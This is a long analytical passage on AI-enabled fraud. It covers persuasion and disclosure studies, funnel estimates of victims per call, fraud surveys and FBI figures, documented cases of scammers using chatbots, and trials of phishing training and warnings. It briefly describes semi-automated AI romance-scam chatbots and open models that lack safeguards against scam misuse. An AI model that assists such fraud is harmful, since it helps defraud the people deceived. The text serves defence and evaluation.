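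The persuasion experiments don't test whether people would avoid persuasion by declining to talk to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of messages, and participants who had read the instructions then stayed slightly longer than those without a label. Disclosure may protect people mainly by letting them decline a conversation, and an experiment that pays them to have one can't measure that effect.

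A pleasant voice could weaken any protection that comes from recognising an AI. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 people who use assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities were linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment.

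These users presumably know that Alexa is a machine, so the finding suggests that people can recognise an AI and still be less cautious with it. But the study didn't assign people to different voices, so it may be that users who worry less about security enjoy their assistants more. Perceiving less risk also isn't the same as disclosing information. To test whether the voice affects disclosure, an experiment would have to give people the same assistant with either a flat or a lively voice and compare what they told it.

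### What disclosure rules can reach

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. California also has a bot disclosure law. Such rules are easiest to justify for businesses that want to stay within the law. An honest company will tell people that an AI is calling, which gives them a chance to hang up. A regulator can also prove more easily that a caller failed to identify itself as an AI than that it intended to deceive.

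These rules could cover cases like one in Brisbane in 2026, described in the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). An agent called "Daniel" rang a radio presenter to talk about selling property. It didn't say at first that it was an AI, and she took several minutes to realise.

One objection to requiring AI callers to identify themselves is that a fraudster who is already posing as a bank won't comply. If Ballot and colleagues are right that people yield more to someone they believe is human, a dishonest operator also gains by not disclosing the AI. Disclosure by honest operators could make the undisclosed AI callers more convincing. Suppose there are 50 human callers and 50 AI callers, and nobody can tell them apart by voice. Without disclosure, there is a 50 per cent chance that any caller is an AI. If 45 of the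 AI callers identify themselves, only 5 of the remaining 55 callers are AI, and the chance falls to 9 per cent. A listener is right to be less suspicious of those 55 on average, but the 5 undisclosed AI callers are the ones most likely to be dishonest.

Requiring operators to disclose a chatbot's purpose would give people more useful information than requiring them to disclose that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's law on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and, where they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. Operators can lie about their purpose too, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Honest campaigns would also suffer from disclosure, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. This gives campaigns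 a reason to describe their aims as blandly as the law allows.

For preventing fraud, the researchers who ran the 16-clip test prefer systems that verify who is calling to listeners' judgement of voices. A person can do something similar by ringing the bank back on a number they already have. That check works equally well against a human impostor, and it doesn't depend on recognising an AI.

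## How far study results carry over to ordinary life

The best argument against applying study results to ordinary life is that most people who get a fraudulent call don't answer or soon hang up, so they never have to decide whether to trust the caller. Experiments largely leave these people out. The argument holds however convincing the agent is.

### From a thousand calls to three victims

Several things have to happen in turn before a call costs someone money:

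victims per call = P(answers) × P(stays on) × P(believes) × P(complies) × P(loses money)

Each P is the probability of that step among people who took the one before. The table follows 1,000 calls, using invented figures.

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the call | 20% | 200 |
| Stay on until the request | 10% | 20 |
| Believe the caller | 60% | 12 |
| Comply | 75% | 9 |
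| Lose money | 33% | 3 |

Suppose a fraudster calls 1,000 people, of whom 20 stay on the line, 9 comply and 3 lose money. The fraudster gets compliance from 0.9 per cent of calls and money from 0.3 per cent. An experiment that pays people to stay on the line starts with the 20, so it reports a compliance rate of 45 per cent. Some people who comply lose nothing, because their bank stops the payment or the password doesn't work without a hardware token. The example also assumes that people believe the caller before they comply, although some comply without fully believing.

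Similarly, 40 per cent of the people who pressed 1 during the recorded pay office calls at Arizona State University fell for the trick, but they made up only 6.5 per cent of everyone called.

The number of victims per call is the product of the rates at which people answer, stay on the line and comply, so moderate errors in several of these rates compound into a large one. If each rate in a study is twice the true rate, the study's estimate of victims per call is eight times the true number.

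### Errors in both directions

Study volunteers comply more readily than people in ordinary life because they want to help and, when the passwords are invented or the study provides the money, they have nothing of their own to lose. That gives them little reason to hang up, and they may also feel obliged to stay because leaving could cost them their payment.

Other features of experiments make compliance less likely. Taking part in a study puts some people on their guard, and the AI in a published study is often out of date. Many experiments also allow only one conversation through one channel, whereas a fraudster can try again through another. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, found that half of the scams people described used two or more methods of communication. Of the scams that involved a phone call, 70 per cent also involved text messages.

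Researchers' cover stories are also weaker than the best real ones. One woman told Gallup that after she posted online about two missing cats, a caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who said her cat needed treatment costing more than $780. Another woman's father was issuing the payroll when an email, apparently from an employee, asked him to change the bank details for that day's pay. He was busy and changed them immediately. An ethics board would probably not let researchers seek out people in distress and exploit that distress.

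Experiments mostly overstate how many people would answer a call and stay on it, because researchers pay participants to do both. At the later steps, using invented secrets raises the success rate, while participants' suspicion and weak cover stories lower it. A study's rate is therefore almost certainly too high as a forecast of victims per unexpected call. For people already deep in conversation with a well-prepared fraudster, it could be too high or too low.

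Comparisons within a study are more reliable than the rates themselves, although the size of the better agent's lead may not carry over.

### Ninety-three per cent, with no link to click

Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025) report one of the highest figures in this field in *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*. They tested augmented-reality glasses, which show information over the wearer's view. An AI system used the other person's face, voice and public social media posts to suggest what the wearer should say, so the speaker was a person prompted by AI, not a conversational agent.

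The 60 participants were 23 to 62 years old, with an average age of 34, and took turns as attacker and target in staged settings such as a coffee shop. Each took part in three kinds of conversation: one without technology, one with the glasses and an AI model, and one with the full system, which also planned how to build trust. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40 per cent said they would "definitely" open a photo link from the person they had talked to, and 53.3 per cent said "probably". For adding the person as a friend on a social app, the figures were 43.3 and 50 per cent.

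In their abstract, Bi and colleagues describe 93.3 per cent of participants as "susceptible to email phishing", but they report only stated willingness, and nobody had to decide whether to open a real link. Opening a photo from someone you have just met and liked isn't necessarily a mistake, especially when that person is another participant in a university study. If only answers of "definitely" count as willingness, the rate for the link falls to 40 per cent.

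The experiment also can't show how much the AI contributed to these answers. The researchers compared how much people enjoyed the three kinds of conversation, but they don't report how many people were willing to click after an ordinary chat. If 90 per cent of people would open a photo from anyone they had just had a pleasant conversation with, the AI would have added almost nothing. Trust is also hard to compare. Before the conversation, 26.7 per cent gave the other person the top score of 5, and afterwards 76.7 per cent gave a 4 or a 5. Trust may well have risen, but the first figure leaves out people who gave a 4.

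Fifty-six of 60 people were willing to click, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 84 to 97 per cent. The study's other problems are more serious than this sampling error.

### Small rates at large volume

The harm depends on the number of victims, whereas the sceptics' argument is about rates. At three victims per 1,000 calls, a million calls would produce 3,000 victims. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in the United States in 2025, or about 7.5 per person. Not all of these were fraudulent, and it is unclear how many were made by AI agents, because the American telecoms regulator's definition of a robocall includes both recordings and artificial voices.

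Gallup's survey allows a rough check on the invented chain. It estimates that about 15 million American adults lost money to a scam in 2025, and 15 per cent of the scams that people described began with a phone call. That suggests about 2.3 million victims of phone scams, compared with 30.7 billion robocalls over the year:

2.3 million / 30.7 billion ≈ 1 in 13,000

The average robocall was therefore about one-fortieth as productive as the calls in the table. The true gap is uncertain because many robocalls weren't scams and human callers defrauded some of the victims. Very few calls succeed, as the sceptics say, but more than two million people still lost money.

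An AI agent could change these numbers by taking over conversations that a recording can't have. A fraudster who uses recordings needs a person to talk to everyone who shows interest, which limits how many interested people the operation can handle. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) simulated romance scams in *Cheap Date?* and found that medium-sized AI models could cut costs by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. If people became a tenth as likely to comply but the operator could afford ten times as many conversations, the number of victims would stay the same.

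### What fraud surveys can and can't show

Population surveys avoid the main weakness of experiments because they cover fraud that people encountered in their own lives, but they miss scams that people have forgotten or never noticed.

In Gallup's survey from January and February 2026, 5.8 per cent of adults said they had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimates the total loss at $68 billion. The interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because the average loss depends heavily on a few people who lost a great deal. Half of the scams cost $500 or less.

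If everyone faced the same independent risk of 5.8 per cent each year, the share who had lost money at least once after ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

Multiplying one year's rate of fraud losses is a poor way to estimate how vulnerable people are over a lifetime. It gives a higher figure than the 24 per cent of adults who said they had ever lost money to fraud. The gap may exist because fraud has become more common, because some people lose money repeatedly while others never do, or because people forget old losses.

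Gallup's survey can't separate scams run by AI agents from other fraud. According to the people who described them, 12 per cent of the scams "included AI or a deepfake", which could mean a chatbot, a cloned voice or a fake celebrity in an advertisement. The true share could be higher or lower, because victims may have missed AI but people also often mistake human voices for it. Many scams also needed no conversation. Forty per cent involved a website that collected personal or financial information, and 17 per cent began when someone made a purchase on a website.

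Pew Research Center surveyed 9,397 American adults in April 2025. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports that 24 per cent said a scam email, text or call had at some point led them to give away personal information. This is the closest population figure to the disclosure rates in experiments, but it covers a lifetime of attempts rather than a single conversation. Twenty-one per cent had lost money to an online scam or attack, and 32 per cent had experienced at least one of six kinds of scam or attack in the past year. The latter figure is far higher than Gallup's annual rate because it includes crimes such as card fraud, which a thief can commit without deceiving the cardholder.

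Gottfried and colleagues can't separate AI agents from other fraud, because they asked people only to predict AI's effects. Sixty-eight per cent expected it to make online scams and attacks more common. Their survey is also an unreliable measure of how many scam attempts people receive. Thirty-one per cent of adults said they got scam calls at least daily, which implies at least 30 billion calls a year, about as many as all the robocalls in the country. Two-thirds of that group said they got several a day, which would push the total higher. Human callers may account for some of the excess over robocalls, but people probably also count annoying sales calls as scams.

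### Complaints to the FBI

Official figures on scams are based on victims' reports, and most victims don't file one. Gallup found that only 13 per cent of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or federal law enforcement. The share rose from 3 per cent of scams that cost less than $125 to 20 per cent of those that cost $2,000 or more. This helps to explain why the median loss to phone fraud in FTC reports, which Altwlkany and colleagues give as $1,835, is much higher than Gallup's median for all scams.

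The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI marked 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 per cent) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of all losses).

These figures can't separate fraud by AI agents from other fraud either. The FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, so a complaint about a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI would count even if people had written every message. Investment scams account for 71 per cent of the labelled losses. A victim who spent a month talking to an AI agent without realising it would have no reason to mention AI, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

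Larger estimates don't solve this problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America estimate that puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the $148 billion total are about seven times the corresponding FBI figures. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's number scaled up for unreported crime, so it has the same uncertainty about what the label means.

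The surveys and complaints show that younger adults are more likely to lose money to online fraud, but older victims lose more on average. Pew found that 26 per cent of adults under 30 had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In complaints to the FBI, however, the average loss was about $38,500 for people aged 60 and over and $5,000 for people in their twenties. An experiment that counts compliance but not the size of the loss would miss this difference in losses.

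### AI agents in real fraud

The best evidence of AI use in real fraud comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models. They can often tell that a fraudster used AI and what for, but they usually can't see how many people ignored the fraudster's messages. They also choose which cases to publish.

The closest documented case to an autonomous agent is a dating scam from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The operators combined an automated AI chatbot with ChatGPT prompts they typed themselves. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that the scam pressed victims to complete tasks that required large payments, and that OpenAI estimated it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

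OpenAI established the AI's role from the operation's accounts, which it then banned. It calls the operation "semi-automated", so people still did part of the work and the losses can't all be attributed to the chatbot. The figure of hundreds of victims a month also doesn't give a compliance rate, because the number of men who talked to the chatbot is unknown.

In other cases, AI helped human fraudsters instead of replacing them. Anthropic (2025) listed a romance scam bot among its cases of misuse. *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* reports that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users on the messaging app Telegram and helped them write warm, flattering messages in languages they didn't speak well. One user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. The 10,000 figure counts the bot's users, not victims, and a person still decided what to send.

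*OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, in which a criminal group used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations and write promotional material. OpenAI judged from the scammers' messages that the group might have dealt with hundreds of targets. In those messages, the scammers also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

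None of these cases documents an AI agent that took a victim from first contact to payment without human help. This is consistent with *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which describes romance scams that still depended on human labour. The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence that autonomous agents are rare, because AI companies have no account to inspect when a fraudster runs an open-source model on their own computers. In the simulation by Francis and colleagues, medium-sized open-source models were vulnerable to this kind of misuse, while the safety features of the most advanced models resisted it.

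Investigators can also look at what fraudsters buy. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) used public information to examine two software suites whose makers marketed them on Telegram, accepted cryptocurrency and offered features for hiding the user's identity. Advertisements show what is for sale, but not how well a product works or how many victims its buyers found.

Researchers have begun to collect live scam conversations by posing as victims. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system called CHATTERBOX, which places invented people online and uses a language model to answer any scammer who contacts them. It can also obstruct the scammer, for example by claiming not to have an Android phone, and record what happens next. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that what happens when the scammers' side is automated too remains "largely unexplored". Decoys like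 these could help show how often an AI writes the scammer's messages, but not how often real people comply, because the supposed victim is also a machine. To measure that, investigators would need a fraud operation's own records showing everyone it contacted, whether a person or an AI wrote each message, and who paid.

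## What security-awareness training changes

Employers run the largest experiments on social engineering, because they can send harmless phishing emails to their own staff and compare those who have been trained with those who haven't. Almost all of this evidence concerns email, so it is only an indirect guide to how well training would work against an AI agent, which, unlike a phishing email, can answer an objection and ask again.

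### Email training in large workplaces

Embedded training is based on the sensible idea that people learn most from a lesson that comes straight after their own mistake. In early laboratory studies, volunteers who took part in role-plays and got such lessons became better at spotting phishing. But in *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training didn't make them more resistant to phishing and may even have made them more susceptible.

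*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at UC San Diego Health in California. In 2023 the organisation sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, and anyone who clicked on the link failed. It randomly divided them into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. In the other four, they saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

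Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of 13.76 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04 per cent of the training groups. That difference of 1.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does little to protect a large employer that one click could harm. None of the four kinds of training was consistently better than the others.

The effect on someone who actually sees a training page may be larger, because embedded training reaches only people who fail. About 10 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, and 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth. If that share rose steadily, about 30 per cent of a training group had seen a page before the average later email. Suppose the pages had no effect on anyone else. The effect on those who had seen one would then be roughly

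1.7 / 0.30 ≈ 6 percentage points

That is a worthwhile improvement for one person, but most staff never got it in time.

UC San Diego Health also requires a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they failed. They had expected one because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes rise after a course and return to their old level within about five months, or one month in one study. Nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so there was no group without it to compare against, and the result doesn't show that the course is useless.

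Rozema and Davis ran a trial at an American financial technology company where training was compulsory. They randomly assigned staff to video lectures with a quiz, to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to a control group that got its training after the study. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained staff, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the control group.

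The company needed most employees to finish their annual training, which left only 462 people in the control group. The interval for the effect of training is therefore wide, from a click rate about 2 points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The 1.7-point fall in San Diego lies within that range, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

Training may have helped more with the hardest emails, where its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis don't count this as support for their prediction that the effect would depend on difficulty, although the p-value for the overall pattern (0.014) is below the usual threshold. If the company spread the hard emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received one, so the pattern needs a larger test.

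An earlier analysis looked much more encouraging. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a conference poster about roughly 4,000 people, Rozema and Davis (2025) stated that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37 per cent. But in the full sample, 9.9 per cent of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9 per cent of the control group. That relative increase of 11 per cent could be due to chance.

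### Two-thirds fewer clicks, or two points

The San Diego results can look quite different depending on whether the reduction is stated in relative or absolute terms. The table compares the control group with the average of the four training groups.

| Email about | Control | Trained | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A problem with a login | 3.44% | 1.13% | 2.3 points | 67% |
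| A traffic ticket | 20.39% | 18.27% | 2.1 points | 10% |
| Holiday policy | 31.02% | 30.75% | 0.3 points | 1% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.76% | 12.04% | 1.7 points | 13% |

For every 1,000 people who received it, training prevented 23 clicks on the login email and 21 on the traffic ticket. These absolute reductions were similar, but the relative reduction was 67 per cent for the login email and only 10 per cent for the traffic ticket, because few people would have clicked on the login email without training. A training company that tested only the login email could truthfully advertise a two-thirds reduction, even though nearly a third of its customers' staff would still click on a message about holidays.

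Ho and colleagues report a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent, less than the 13 per cent in the table. Their figure is a reduction in the odds of failing, from a statistical model that adjusts for the type of email and for how often each person had failed before. Training can prevent earlier failures, so adjusting for them may hide part of its effect.

### A year of compulsory training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable workplace result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies under one owner throughout 2024. Anyone who failed a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate was 8.5 per cent in January, before the compulsory courses began, and averaged 4.2 per cent in the last three months of the year.

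Tóth and colleagues describe this as a robust and lasting effect of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show what the failure rate would have been without the courses. Nobody received the same email twice, and failure rates for individual emails ranged from zero to 36 per cent, so an easier mix later in the year could have produced some of the fall. The rate was lowest in August, when many staff were on holiday.

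The researchers also point out that about 70 per cent of the people who failed once didn't fail again, and they credit the immediate feedback. But most people would fail only once even if they learned nothing. Overall, 5.1 per cent of emails led to a failure, and each person received about ten. If everyone had the same 5.1 per cent chance each time, the share of those who failed that would do so exactly once is

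(10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹) / (1 − 0.949¹⁰) ≈ 0.32 / 0.41 ≈ 78 per cent

Repeat failures were therefore more common than this simple model predicts, probably because some people are more vulnerable than others. Feedback may still have helped, but the 70 per cent figure isn't evidence that it did.

The results for new employees are more suggestive. When the companies were hiring, newcomers made up less than 10 per cent of staff but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. Established staff had been through more tests and courses, but they also knew what a normal message from the personnel department looked like, which would protect them with or without training.

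The study found no meaningful link between failure and either urgency or authority. Emails that asked for help, seemed to come from inside the company or included personal details were slightly more likely to fool staff, though every correlation was below 0.1. Tóth and colleagues suggest that staff have grown used to urgent and authoritative messages. That would fit the idea that people can learn to treat a cue as a warning, but the emails also differed in many other ways, and most used authority, which left few without it for comparison.

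The study also recorded the lower failure rate only while the testing and training continued, so it can't show how quickly people would have gone back to their old habits if the programme had stopped in June.

### Why the trials disagree

Measuring the effect of training requires a control group, because failure rates also depend on which email is sent. In San Diego, 31 per cent of untrained people clicked on the email about holidays and 3 per cent on the one about a login. An employer without a control group that sent the holiday email in January and the login email in June would have seen failures fall by nine-tenths without any training. Changing the email can easily affect the failure rate more than training, which seems to lower it by a couple of percentage points.

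Hard test emails attract about twice as many clicks as easy ones, so an employer can lower its click rate, deliberately or not, by making its tests easier. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target click rate such as 2 per cent could reach it by sending unconvincing tests, while its staff remained just as easy to fool with a good email.

Repeated testing may also teach people to recognise the tests, which lowers the failure rate without protecting them from a criminal whose emails look different. Comparing trained staff with a control group that receives the same emails excludes most of this effect, because the control group gets much of the same practice, but comparing failure rates in January and December includes it. Testing only once would miss many vulnerable people: a single test would have identified 10 per cent of the San Diego staff, when more than half clicked at some point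 in eight months.

Ho and colleagues emphasise how little attention people pay to the training. Staff completed only 24 per cent of the sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. In one of the laboratory studies with better results, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. Among people who received interactive exercises, those who finished at least one had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than those who finished none.

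That difference may be due to the kind of person who finishes an exercise. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished a page of advice did no better than people who closed it, which they take as a sign that the interactive exercises taught something. This isn't conclusive, because people could finish the page by scrolling to a button but had to answer every question to finish an exercise. Those who finished an exercise may therefore have been more careful to begin with.

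The evidence is mixed on whether lack of attention to training is the whole problem, in which case compulsory training would solve it. The fall that Tóth and colleagues saw is consistent with that explanation. But the trained staff at the financial technology company had all completed their course, and it had no detectable effect on them. In San Diego, people who had spent more time on training pages weren't less likely to fail. None of these trials randomly assigned people to compulsory or optional training, which would test the explanation directly.

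Part of the benefit of training may come simply from reminding people that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up to the 15-month study, by the same team, in which embedded training slightly reduced failures. People who got only an email warning of consequences for failing another test did just as well.

### Reports as well as failures

Supporters of phishing tests reply that reports matter as well as failures. If one employee reports an email, the security team can remove it from everyone else's inbox. Lain and colleagues found that employee reporting works in a large company. It helped detect new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over a long period. In the NIST and Walmart test, more than twice as many employees reported the email as clicked on it.

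The San Diego trial recorded clicks but not reports, so it could have missed an increase in reporting. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7 per cent of trained staff reported the email, compared with 8.9 per cent of the control group, and the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 3.5 percentage points. Reporting is useful, but their trial doesn't show that training increases it.

Even a modest reporting rate is enough to raise the alarm about a mass email. If 9.6 per cent of people report it, the rate across the whole trial, the chance of at least one report from 50 recipients is

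1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

At least one click is as likely as at least one report, so it matters which comes first. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 emails that had been both clicked on and reported, and found that nine were reported before anyone clicked. They describe this as a form of organisational resilience, but it is about what chance alone would produce. If people report and click equally quickly, the first response will be a report in about *r*/(*r* + *c*) of cases, where *r* is the reporting rate and *c* the click rate. With 9.6 per cent reporting and 10.4 per cent clicking, that is 48 per cent, or about eight of the 17 emails.

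Half of the reports came within 21 minutes. Even if someone has already clicked, a security team that acts quickly, or software that acts automatically, could use a report to protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the message.

Employee reports may help less against an AI agent. When 500 people receive the same email, the security team can easily find and delete every copy once somebody reports it. An agent can write a different message to each person or phone people one at a time, and a phone call leaves nothing to delete. The team can still warn staff that somebody is calling employees and posing as IT support, so it helps if employees report calls even when they have refused the request.

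### Practising on simulated conversations

Several research groups have begun using AI to rehearse whole conversations, which comes closer to what an agent does. They draw on inoculation theory, the idea that a weakened version of an attack prepares people to resist a stronger one. A known drawback is that people may also become suspicious of genuine messages, such as a call from their real IT department, without getting better at recognising fraud.

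In *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent plays a scammer and another plays the target, while the user advises the target in real time. The target reacts to the advice, and users get feedback on what they spotted and missed. The design lets people see a scammer's methods without facing the pressure themselves, and it draws on the finding that people learn by teaching.

The researchers divided 150 people among four versions: the conversation alone, with multiple-choice questions, with advice-giving, or with both. People given both the questions and the advice-giving recognised scams 8 per cent better than those who saw only the conversation, and were more confident that protective steps work. They were not significantly worse at recognising legitimate conversations, though the groups, each with fewer than 40 people, were too small to rule out a modest increase in suspicion.

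In *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Chinese undergraduates talked to an AI scammer with a voice and a face, which attempted one of ten common types of fraud on them. If they hesitated, the agent tried to keep them in the conversation. Afterwards it explained which techniques it had used and asked them to reflect on their choices. Students in the comparison group read official material about the same type of fraud. All 846 students then answered eight multiple-choice questions about how fraud works.

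The simulation raised scores by 0.86 points from a baseline of about 35.5. The interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6 points, and the effect is very small by the usual standards (*d* = 0.15). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the students had little room to improve because 92 per cent had already had anti-fraud lessons. The paper's group averages differ by only 0.33 points, which doesn't match the reported test result, so either the averages or the test result may be misprinted.

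The survey platform assigned people at random, but 455 finished in the reading group and only 391 in the simulation group. If less interested students were more likely to quit the simulation, that alone could explain a difference this small. Those who finished the simulation were enthusiastic about it and said they firmly intended to protect themselves.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a scam when they were looking for one, and Yuan and colleagues tested what students knew minutes after a lesson. Neither study measured whether people would comply with a scam, nor did the study of the "security flight simulator" for people who use AI assistants. Recognising a scam does not always stop people from complying, since some people who gave their secret to ViKing had suspected something was wrong.

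### Reminders and interruptions

Training has to change what someone does weeks or months later. A reminder comes just before the contact, so people have less time to forget it, but the employer has to guess when they will need it. A warning that interrupts people as they act comes at the right moment, but only if software has already detected a problem. The instructions that reduced disclosure to ViKing were reminders, because the volunteers got them minutes before the calls.

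Yeng (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a reminder at a large Norwegian hospital. About 830 staff received one of two questionnaires at random, one of which included a reminder of the conflict between knowing about phishing and clicking anyway. The hospital then sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Among those who answered the questionnaire with the reminder, 14 of 32 (44 per cent) clicked, compared with 22 of 34 (65 per cent) among those who answered the other one.

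A 21-point reduction in the click rate would be valuable, but the interval runs from a 45-point reduction to a 3-point increase. Yeng's main test, which also included 753 people who hadn't answered either questionnaire, found no significant difference (p = 0.22). That test was a poor measure of the message's effect, because those 753 people had never seen the message and had chosen not to take part. Their click rate was 53 per cent, which suggests that the comparison group's 65 per cent may have been high by chance. A trial would need about 84 people in each group, more than twice as many as Yeng had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 65 to 44 per cent.

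The evidence for interrupting people is stronger. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues gave 1,320 people an inbox of 15 emails, three of them phishing, and asked them to check whether the links worked, without mentioning phishing. Most participants saw a warning when they moved the mouse over a phishing link, and a control group saw none. Some versions of the warning disabled the link for two to five seconds, while others let people continue only by clicking on the true web address inside the warning.

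| What people saw | Clicks on phishing links |
|---|---|
| No warning | 87.5% |
| Any warning | 43.9% |
| Warnings with a delay | 42.2% |
| Warnings without a delay | 50.5% |
| Warnings with only the true address clickable | 38.5% |
| Warnings with the original link clickable too | 49.2% |

The warning itself accounted for most of the effect, and the restrictions added 8 to 11 points. In the main test, results for two-second and five-second delays did not differ significantly, which suggests that a brief interruption is enough to break the habit of clicking.

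These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, since the task was to check links and 59 per cent of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in a study. This affects the comparisons less. But the reduction of more than 40 points from warnings can't be compared directly with the 1.7 points from training in San Diego, because the trial put a warning on every phishing email. A real filter misses some, and people need training to deal with those.

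The trial also included a false alarm, a genuine email whose link set off the warning. People avoided that link about as often as the phishing links. With a delay, for example, 41 per cent clicked on it and 42 per cent clicked on the phishing links. The control group clicked on about 85 per cent of the main links in genuine emails. Most people seem to have obeyed the warning instead of using it to judge the link, so the warning's value depends on how accurately the software flags suspicious links.

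Software can also warn people during a phone call. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on transcripts of Korean phone scams to recognise a scam in progress and predict what the caller would say next. They then played a scripted call from a fake prosecutor to 98 people, who knew that the caller might be a fraudster. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked about money, and the third saw the model's predictions throughout. Participants rated their suspicion at each of five stages, and the table gives the averages for the last three stages.

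| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Running alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asking for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announcing a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that running alerts keep people suspicious and that a single warning doesn't differ significantly from none. The table is more favourable to the single warning, whose group started out less suspicious than the group with running alerts but ended almost as suspicious. Between the first two rows, suspicion rose by 2.1 points with one warning, 1.6 with running alerts and 1.1 with neither. The groups, of about 33 people each, were too small to tell which kind of warning is better.

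The experiment measured suspicion, and nobody on the call had to decide whether to pay or hang up. The call was always a scam, so the experiment can't show whether the alerts would have made people doubt a real prosecutor. Still, because this kind of warning responds to what the caller asks for, it could work equally well whether the caller is a person or an AI agent.

### No trial with a live agent

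None of these trials trained people and later had a live AI agent try to get something from them. The students who used *ImmuniFraug* talked to an AI scammer, but only as part of their training. The effect of training on compliance with AI agents is therefore unmeasured.

Training on phishing emails probably helps little with phone calls, because it teaches people to check links and senders' addresses, which a call doesn't have. Hoffman and colleagues note that practice with quizzes helps most when the later situation resembles the quiz. A simple rule may carry over better. An employee who has learned never to give a password to a caller can apply the rule without working out whether the caller is honest or human. ViKing's results suggest that such rules help while they are fresh, but don't show how long the effect lasts.

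To test training properly, researchers would randomly assign employees to receive it or not, wait several months, and then have an AI agent phone them unannounced and ask for a password. The software could record that someone had started to give a password without storing it, much as the Arizona calls recorded only whether people pressed a digit. The agent should be able to respond to objections, and researchers should count reports to the security team as well as disclosures.

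The trial would have to be large, because few people are likely to comply with a real call. If 2 per cent of untrained staff gave the agent a password and training halved that, researchers would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

people in each group. With human callers that would be a major undertaking. At ViKing's price of 39 cents a call, ringing all 4,600 people once would cost about $1,800.
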